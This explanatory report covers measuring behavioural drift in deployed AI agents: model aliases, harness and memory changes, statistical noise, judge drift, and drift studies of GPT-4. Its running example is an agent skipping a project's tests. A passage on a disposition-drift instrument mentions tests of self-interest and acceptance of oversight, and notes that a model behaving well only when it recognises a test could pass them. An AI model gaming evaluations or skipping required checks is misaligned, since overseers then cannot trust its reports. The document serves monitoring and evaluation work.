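# Measuring behavioral change in deployed AI agents whose underlying models keep changing

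## What can change in a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action until the task ends. This software, called the harness, also supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), the tools and the default settings, and it manages long sessions. Many agents also have a memory, which is text they store in one session and read in later ones.

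An agent in daily use can start behaving differently even if its user does nothing to change it. The provider may have replaced the model or altered a setting, or the agent's memory may have grown. Sometimes the agent hasn't changed, but the user has started giving it harder work or judging it by a different standard. Drift is a change over time in how a system responds to the same inputs, whatever the cause. The cause matters because a changed model and a bad line in a memory file need different fixes.

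Suppose a developer has used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, every working day from June to early December 2026. She wants to know whether it skips her project's tests more or less often than it did in June, and why. The harness was at version 2.1.158 in the first week of June, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), and at 2.1.335 on 3 December, when Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first listed that number. That is almost one version number a day, though some may not have reached users. The model also changed. Opus 4.8 became the default for several kinds of account in the last week of May, and Opus 5 became the default Opus model in the week of 20 July, according to Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026).

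Eight things determine what she observes, and different people control them.

| Part | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn input into output | The provider; the user, by picking another model |
| Serving | Hardware, numerical precision (how finely the hardware rounds its arithmetic), routing of requests, safety filters | The provider, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
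| Provider settings | Defaults such as reasoning effort, which governs how much a model reasons before it answers or acts | The provider; often the user can override them |
| Harness | System prompt, tools, handling of long sessions | The harness maker; the user, by updating or adding tools |
| Memory and instruction files | Text the agent reads again in each session | The user, colleagues, the IT department, the agent itself |
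| Current conversation | Requests, corrections, and the files and command output so far | The user, the agent, and anyone whose text the tools bring in |
| Tasks and users | What people ask for, and who asks | The users and their employer |
| Scoring method | Automatic tests, human ratings, or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) | Whoever measures; also the provider of the judge model |

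### Aliases and snapshots

A user outside the company cannot inspect a commercial model's weights and usually has only its name to go by. Some names refer to snapshots, which the provider says it will not alter. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version without changing the name. In *Models overview*, written when Opus 4.1 was current, Anthropic said that it moved aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release, and recommended specific versions for production use. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists chat-latest, a name for whichever model was then in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 28 May 2026 and updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so a team that used it as a judge model throughout that summer and autumn was using four different versions under the same name.

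A model's name no longer shows whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Older snapshots had a date in their names, and the undated name was the alias. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Anthropic dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the name is an alias. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases.

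These are companies' statements about their own conduct. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, went further in a 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Sanders said OpenAI never silently changes a model in its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), explicitly excepting chatgpt-4o-latest. A silent update here is a change to the model, its serving or its settings that the provider does not disclose to users when it happens.

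A model's behavior can change even if its provider keeps a commitment not to change the weights. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can all change while the model's name stays the same. It adds that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation when a previously stable model behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later, without changing their names, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded their understanding of images. The bug affected any tests of either model on screenshots before the fix, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

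### Harness, settings and memory

A provider can change a model's behavior a good deal without changing its weights. In January 2026, OpenAI kept the name GPT-5.2 Instant but made the model more conversational by default, in what its *Model release notes* (2026) call a system prompt update.

Coding agents have more parts that can change. In the Claude Code changelog for 30 October to 10 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed more than a hundred changes. Most concern sign-in, billing, permissions or cloud hosting, but several could alter how the agent does a task. From 3 November, subagents (helpers that do part of a job for the main agent) running on a different model from the main conversation stopped inheriting the session's reasoning effort and instead used the level saved for their own model, or its default. On 6 November Anthropic changed the text the model reads after a safeguard stops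 a subagent, to instruct the model to retry with a narrower prompt or tell the user. Previously, the model might have done the subagent's work itself. On 9 November Anthropic changed the model setting for people on two subscription plans who had chosen Fable 5.1. The new setting was "fable", which by then meant Fable 5.2. Users could switch back if they noticed the change.

Two colleagues using the same version of a harness may still be running different configurations. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which turn parts of the program on or off, from a server. The same changelog introduces a setting that stops the fetching, after which every flag takes its built-in value.

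Memory gives the user and the agent each some control over how the agent's behavior changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behavior depends on state accumulated before the current task, whether or not it runs around the clock. That state includes saved permissions, credentials and records of open tasks, as well as ordinary memories. The survey's examples of failures all develop slowly. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it matches a search more strongly, and a procedure learned from one success can run again in a situation it does not fit.

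Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the two forms of memory in the developer's case: instruction files, which people write, and auto memory, which the agent writes from her corrections and preferences. An IT department can install an instruction file that applies to the whole machine and that she cannot switch off. Her team shares another through the project's version control, and a third is hers alone. Auto memory is on by default. A user correction (a message or action telling the agent that it did something wrong or should do it differently) can therefore affect both the conversation where she makes it and, through a note, sessions weeks later.

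Any addition, change or deletion in this stored text is a memory edit, whether or not she made it. A colleague's commit, for example, can change her agent overnight. Adding text may also affect behavior simply by making the file longer, since Anthropic warns that the model follows longer instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory load at the start of a session, so a new note near the top can push an old one past the limit.

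### Capability and behavior

In their 2023 essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under some prompt, from its behavior, which is what it does under a given prompt. Any claim that a model has declined has to take this distinction into account. A model may fail to show a capability it has, and fine-tuning (further training after the main run) can bring a capability out or suppress it.

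A widely shared test compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 snapshots, and the later one seemed much worse at judging whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version checked the divisors in most cases, so the apparent decline was a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of capability.

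Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between capability and behavior may be little comfort to users whose workflows stop working, even if a new prompt would fix them. But the distinction determines what evidence a claim needs. If the developer's agent skips the tests under her usual instructions, she has evidence about its behavior. To show that it can no longer run them properly, she would also have to try other instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to hold steady while behavior changes, but they are discussing a company that repeatedly fine-tunes one pre-trained model. When the default model changes from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, both can change.

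### What it means for a change to be the cause

The effect of a change is the difference between what the agent did and what it would have done on the same tasks without the change. An agent can handle the same task differently on two tries, so both behaviors are expressed as rates over many runs. The developer can observe the first rate but not the second, because the runs without the change never happened. Every method for finding causes is a way of estimating that second rate.

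Comparing the weeks before a model change with the weeks after can't isolate the model's effect if something else changed at the same time. Suppose that in the week when Opus 5 became the default, the developer also added a line to her instruction file telling the agent to run the tests before finishing. The agent skipped the tests on 30 percent of tasks before that week and on 18 percent afterwards. The following table uses invented figures to show the percentage of tasks on which the agent would skip the tests under each combination of model and instruction file, for five possible explanations of the drop.

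| What was true | Old model, no line | New model, no line | Old model, with line | New model, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model mattered | 30 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Only the line mattered | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Either one was enough | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| It took both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| The model did harm and the line more than made up for it | 30 | 40 | 8 | 18 |

She has seen only the figures in the first and last columns, which are the same in every row. Collecting ten times as many tasks would make the 30 and the 18 more precise but leave the middle columns blank. Where either change alone was enough to produce the full 12-point difference, even a complete table doesn't determine how much of it to attribute to each change, because the model accounts for all 12 points if it is counted first and none if it is counted second.

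She could fill in one of the middle columns by deleting the line and rerunning the tasks on the new model. A result near 40 would show that the upgrade had made things worse, which would not be visible from the before-and-after figures. Filling in the remaining column requires the old model, which is available only until the retirement date Anthropic sets for that model name. Real cases can be more complicated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 that each had their own schedule and affected a different part of the traffic, and that together looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

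### Four threats to a before-and-after comparison

The threat in the table above, another event happening at the same time, is close to normal for these products. In the week that Opus 5 became the default, Anthropic also updated the harness from version 2.1.214 to 2.1.219. The effect a developer would attribute to the new model therefore includes any effects of those releases.

The measuring instrument can change while the agent stays the same. This can happen when the alias for a judge model starts pointing to a different model, or when ordinary monitoring changes what it counts. On 9 November, Anthropic stopped counting two built-in hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work) in some of the totals that Claude Code exports for monitoring. A chart of those totals would show a drop on the day of the update even if the agent worked as before.

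A change in the mix of tasks can change an agent's average success rate even if the agent performs the same on each kind of task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones all year. In June, 80 percent of its tasks are easy, and it succeeds on 82 percent overall. By November, the developer trusts it with more hard tasks, so only 40 percent are easy and its overall success rate is 16 points lower, at 66 percent.

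Regression to the mean is the least intuitive of the four. An unusually bad stretch is usually part bad luck, and luck does not carry over, so the next stretch tends to be better whatever anyone does. Suppose an agent handles 20 tasks a week and fails 20 percent of them at random. It averages four failures a week, but over 26 weeks there is a better than even chance of at least one week with eight or more. If the developer edits the instruction file after that week, she should expect failures to fall by half or more, even if the edit does nothing. People do edit after failures, and Anthropic suggests adding to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. That is sensible practice, but it means a simple before-and-after comparison will tend to overstate how much the additions helped.

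### Explaining the shift

We can know that a change caused a difference without knowing how. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should address the shift between two versions of a model, together with the intervention that produced it. Most tools for explaining models address a single version, so they can show which words in a prompt drive an answer but not whether those words mattered as much before the update.

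In their formal definition, each model version comes from the previous one through an intervention, *M*ₜ = *I*ₜ(*M*ₜ₋₁), and a metric *B* scores each version for some behavior. A behavioral shift occurs when |*B*(*M*ₜ) − *B*(*M*ₜ₋₁)| exceeds a threshold *ε* that the analyst sets in advance. In their example, a model that gives medical advice tells users in urgent situations to call for help 85 percent of the time. This rises to 90 percent after fine-tuning on medical facts, then falls to 20 percent after a new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. With a threshold of 10 points, only the second change is a shift. Because a prompt counts as an intervention, the definition can cover changes to a harness as well as to weights.

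They also tested the idea on real models, mainly a small one with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice and a second, the placebo, on correct advice with the same training settings. On 93 urgent prompts, the first copy recommended urgent care less often than the original, by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The placebo's change was not statistically significant. The placebo helps show whether any fine-tuning would have had the same result, which a plain before-and-after test cannot do. It does so only loosely, because its interval of −4.3 to 18.3 points includes rises larger than the threshold.

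Comparing an altered model with its original can reveal changes that examining the altered model alone would miss. When Ciaperoni and colleagues examined only the altered model on a sample prompt, "headache" was the most influential word. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most influence. Of the 20 internal features that changed most, eight had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the altered model's 20 most active, so seeing what training had suppressed required the earlier version. They then copied the original's internal state at one late layer into the altered model as it wrote, which restored 11.8 points of the urgent-care rate. Doing the same at an early layer produced no significant recovery.

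Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that tests which catch a shift don't remove the need to understand its mechanism, because a test describes a change without helping anyone predict or reverse the next one. This argument applies most to the company that holds the weights. The developer can give both versions the same prompts, check whether the result holds when the prompts are reworded, and keep her own logs. She cannot copy internal states, and the provider would have to supply a placebo version or the intermediate stages of training. She would also find it harder to identify the cause of a shift. Ciaperoni and colleagues made one known intervention at a time, whereas she has a list of candidates and perhaps an unannounced one as well. The useful part of the proposal for her is naming the two versions and the intervention, fixing the metric and the threshold beforehand, and including a change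 that should have no effect. The threshold should take ordinary variation into account, because a 10-point drop means little if two samples from an unchanged agent often differ by that much.

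## How much apparent change is noise

An unchanged agent can score several points higher or lower the next time someone tests it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests that check each fix. They used two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the highest and lowest success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Someone who ran the benchmark once in June and once in December could therefore see a 3-point drop by chance alone.

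### Where the variation comes from

The software draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output the same every time, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of models served through an API still varies.

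*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this noise to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the service is. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

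In an agent, such differences grow with every step. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by the same model, at temperature 0, to fix an issue in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one attempt continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first attempt, the model looked only in the file it assumed was right and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

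Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce noise. It never reduced the spread between runs in these experiments, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so a tester who did this would be studying an agent that behaves differently from the deployed one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against it.

The choice of tasks adds a second kind of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to which questions were drawn. Their variances add up to the total variance, and repeating the runs reduces only the prediction noise. The developer can ignore data noise if she only wants to know whether her agent has changed on 50 particular tasks, but she has to count both to draw a conclusion about her work in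 general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran one task 52 times, which can give a precise result for that task but doesn't measure how much results would differ on other tasks.

Finally, a judge model can score the same output differently on two occasions, though this usually adds less noise than the agent does. *AgentLens* (2026) reports running one coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. Variation in the overall score came mostly from whether the agent finished the task, which automatic checks decided, and less from the judge.

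### Standard errors and sample sizes

The standard error of a success rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a rate *p* over *n* independent tasks, each run once, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an agent scores 80 percent on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 72 to 88 percent. When two versions of an agent work on different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

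The same arithmetic shows how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose success falls from 80 to 77 percent, about the size of decline that one provider's first tests missed. The developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting it (the power of the test), and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. She needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²

which is about 2,900 runs of each version. At 20 tasks a week, that would take nearly three years on each side of the change. Larger effects are much cheaper to detect because the difference enters as a square. A drop in skipped tests from 30 to 18 percent, as in the earlier example, needs about 195 tasks on each side, or ten weeks.

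Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more efficient. A hard task tends to be hard for both, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two scores on task *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference, the standard error is

SE = √(Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)))

With one pass-or-fail attempt per version, *d*ᵢ is zero on every task where both versions get the same result. The noise therefore depends on the share of tasks where the outcome flips, and flips are common even when the agent hasn't changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports results for two setups that differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have matched. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) flipped between pass and fail, and one project's success rate went from 30 percent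 to zero.

Other studies suggest higher flip rates. The typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies that about 22.5 percent of tasks flip, though most of their agents had success rates well below 80 percent, where outcomes vary more. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. At an 80 percent success rate, this corresponds to different outcomes on 16 percent of tasks. The table shows what each flip rate would mean for detecting the fall from 80 to 77 percent.

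| Design | Distinct tasks | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Same tasks, 22.5 percent flip | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Same tasks, 16 percent flip | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Same tasks, 11.5 percent flip | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Same tasks, 11.5 percent flip, five runs of each | 200 | 1,000 |

The rows based on identical runs slightly underestimate the number of tasks needed, because a real decline can add more flips. If it raised the flip rate from 11.5 to 14.5 percent, the developer would need about 1,260 tasks. The last row assumes that the decline is about equal on every task. In that case, she can repeat runs instead of finding more tasks, but the number of runs doesn't fall. If performance declines much more on some kinds of task than on others, she needs a wider selection of tasks.

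Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. Without pairing, two models with success rates near 50 percent must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with enough repeated answers to average out the prediction noise.

The developer can't get these savings from her everyday work, because she rarely asks for the same thing twice. She would have to keep a fixed set of tasks and run them on each version while it is still available.

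All of these formulas assume that tasks are independent. Ten tasks in the same badly documented project are not, because whatever confuses the agent once may confuse it ten times. Miller recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. For each group *j*, add up how far its scores lie above or below the overall average, and call the total *T*ⱼ. Then

SE = √(Σ*T*ⱼ²) / *n*

When scores in a group rise and fall together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. The deviations tend to cancel if the scores are unrelated, and the result is then close to that of the ordinary formula. A paired comparison uses the differences *d*ᵢ in place of the scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so five runs of 200 tasks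 don't count as 1,000 independent observations. Results from neighboring weeks can also be related, which statisticians call autocorrelation.

### Calibrating a test for drift

A report of "no change" means little without the size of change the test could have missed. In October 2026, Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, published a method for stating that size. The paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

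The basic unit is a stem, a single question designed to reveal one disposition. One set of 30 stems tested self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or access that its task does not require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts human oversight. Each of these stems had six paraphrases. A third set had 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without paraphrases. A judge model sorted every reply as aligned or not. Answers to paraphrases of the same question resemble each other, so Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole stems. Treating the 180 paraphrases in a set as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

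The first check was a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. Each of 40 setups answered every question twice. On self-interest, the rates of aligned answers in the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 setups, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then scored the same replies a second time to see how much of the noise came from the judge. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96 percent. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge. A September study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), similarly put the judge's share at 8 percent.

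A null test can't show that an instrument would detect a real change, so Kaplan deliberately changed two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. For comparison, he used a copy trained only on correct answers, which served the same purpose as the placebo of Ciaperoni and colleagues.

The smallest drift the test would detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier formula. On self-interest, this threshold was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, because it gave the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time and its answers varied little. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many stems.

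By this standard, many published drift figures are too small to interpret. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Combining dispositions into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

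The main results, in percentage points relative to the copy trained on correct advice, were as follows.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to change little until harmful answers made up almost all of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights showed steady drift as the harmful share rose. When 75 percent of the data was harmful, the test with reasoning on ruled out a change in self-interest of more than about 3 points in either direction, while the test with reasoning off found a 30-point drop. Readings of the model's internal state were consistent with the reasoning-off result. At the same 75 percent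 share, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71 percent of the way to its value in the copy trained entirely on harmful answers.

In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at 75 percent harmful from about 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the drift, though less. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so it wasn't covering up bad intentions. Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mostly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also pushes every version toward the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but that can't account for 30 points.

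Measurements of change in a deployed agent need to account for its reasoning effort. If a provider retrained a model in July and lowered its default effort in October, drift from the retraining might not show until October. Someone comparing the agent's behavior before and after October would then attribute the drift to the effort change instead of the retraining. Testing at more than one effort level would help avoid this mistake.

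It is uncertain how far these results apply to deployed agents. Kaplan deliberately fine-tuned two small models and tested them with chat questions, but did not test agents at work or updates by a provider. Most doses had only one training run. Readings of the unmodified Qwen model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the test could detect with reasoning on. The first row of the table compares readings from different servers. Two judge models rated the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the more test-like questions did not drift any less, but a model that deliberately behaved well when it recognized a test could still pass.

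### When the judge changes

An inaccurate judge can still be useful for measuring change. If it scores every answer half a point too low, both versions lose half a point and the difference between them stays the same. This is why Kaplan's null test works whatever the judge's biases. Other consistent errors don't cancel completely. The judge that Kaplan used for medical advice recognized only 77 percent of known harmful answers, so a 10-point rise in harmful advice would appear as about 7.7 points. A judge that favors long answers would favor a new version that writes longer ones.

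If the judge changes between the two measurements, its bias no longer cancels. In Kaplan's September study, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the same answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings differed by a constant 0.36 points, more than the 0.3 points the study had set as the smallest difference of practical interest. Switching judges halfway through a series would therefore have produced an apparent change big enough to matter, even if the model under test had stayed the same.

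The simplest protection against a changing judge is to keep the agent's old outputs, so that the same judge can score both old and new ones. Suppose June's outputs scored 80 percent in June and December's scored 77 percent in December. The developer can have the December judge score the June outputs too. If they now get 77 percent, the change in the judge explains the drop. If they still get 80, the agent's outputs are worse by that judge's standard. For a coding agent, the developer has to store everything the judge looks at, such as the code changes and test results, as well as the final message.

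Re-scoring works when someone already suspects that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to monitor the judge continuously using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have labeled in advance. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor. Product changes can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

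Li's test for a shift works like a series of bets against the judge being unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor score by

*e*ᵢ = 1 + *λ*ᵢ(*q*₀ − *g*ᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is the gap between judge and human, rescaled to between 0 and 1, *q*₀ is its average at the start, and *λ*ᵢ is the bet size, which depends only on earlier results. This version grows when the judge becomes harsher, and a mirror-image version grows when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The team can therefore check after every score without accumulating false alarms. An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property. On streams where nothing changed, a rolling test at the 5 percent level, repeated after every score, raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time.

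A separate process monitors product scores for drops. If only this process raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within a set waiting period, the verdict is that the judge changed.

Li tested the method on human-rated assistant answers and on summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, and never attributed the change to the product. The test's design partly explains that last result, because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responded only to falling scores.

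A stricter scoring prompt was the harder test because it made the product look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in every stream of summaries (120 in Li's results table, though the abstract counts 240). In half of these streams the product had also declined, and Li counts "judge" as the right verdict there too. After this verdict, a team still has to re-score its stored outputs to find out whether the product is worse.

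The method's accuracy depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed an artificial shift in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 58 of 60 streams of summaries, because the product alarm went off before enough anchor scores had come in.

The developer can use the idea without a continuous stream. In the streams of assistant answers, the method typically needed 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores, to detect the new Gemini judge. She could collect that many scores in one sitting whenever she compares two periods. Preparing the anchors would take longer. Li used existing ratings of short texts, but someone would have to read and label her agent's finished work, and relabel it if the team's idea of good work changed. The anchors should also cover the kinds of task she cares about, because Li's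 method pools them all and could miss a change that affected only the judge's scores for, say, database code.

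## Asking the same named model the same questions over time

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The most direct way to look for drift is to save a set of questions and ask them again later. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They gave eight tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of the models, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks.

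| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range (500 ranges) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code passed the tests unedited | 52.0% | 10.0% |
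| Questions that take several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits ends in 1.) On the eighth task, visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 points. GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. On the prime-number task, for example, GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions also shrank from an average of 638.3 characters to 3.9. Given an instruction to think step by step, the March version wrote out its reasoning, while the June version usually answered only yes or no. Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt without that instruction, and the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0. The gap between the versions was about 9 points without the instruction and 33 points with it, so most of the drop came from the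 June version not following the instruction.

OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so Chen and colleagues knew in advance that they were comparing different models, and they measured how much behavior differed between them. They could not have detected a silent update this way, because that requires sending the same questions to one model name over time and finding that the answers have changed. A team that kept calling the March snapshot should have seen none of these differences until OpenAI retired it.

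In the opinion survey, GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, and 27 percent of its answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, and 2.8 percent of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. These repeat runs amount to a null test, and they show that the change between versions was far larger than the noise. They reported no such figure for the medical exam, where 12.2 percent of GPT-4's answers changed while its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points. The June version must have corrected some old errors and made new ones, but we don't know how many of those answers would have changed with the same model.

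### What the revised paper settled

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the first version of the study, which covered four tasks. They objected to the all-prime test and the confusion of behavior with capability, both described earlier, and to a programming test that marked code as failing because of the text around it. The figures above come from a revised version, which addresses some of these objections.

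Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and the drop remained. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had also added composites and found that both versions were mostly guessing. The results differ because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts. Only about 5 percent of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have no factor below 30, and about two thirds end in 5 or an even digit, which makes them easy to recognize as composite. A model that answered "composite" to numbers with those endings and "prime" to everything else would score about 84 percent on the revised test, almost exactly what the March version scored.

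This doesn't prove that the March version used such a rule. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers, judged the logic mostly sound, and found seven correct conclusions. In another run, it wrote out a quotient for every divisor it tried. But the mistakes they published fit the rule well. The model correctly rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as a multiple of 5, but called 4323 prime after getting the division by 3 wrong. The revised test shows that GPT-4's answers changed a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the March version could reliably test a number for primality, and so whether the June version had lost that ability.

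The revision reverses the result on programming. GPT-4's June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which made the code fail when sent straight to the online judge. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. Chen and colleagues still count the marks as a harmful change, because the prompt asked for code only and a program that runs the model's output directly would break. That is a fair point about behavior, but the newer version may still write better code.

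The objection about capability mostly stands. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drift to a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions, which they tested separately. In their most dramatic result, GPT-4's success rate at answering yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent. The June version still put its answers in brackets, but it failed because it capitalized the first letter. Anyone whose software expected lowercase would have had a problem, but could probably have fixed it with a few words in the prompt or one line of code.

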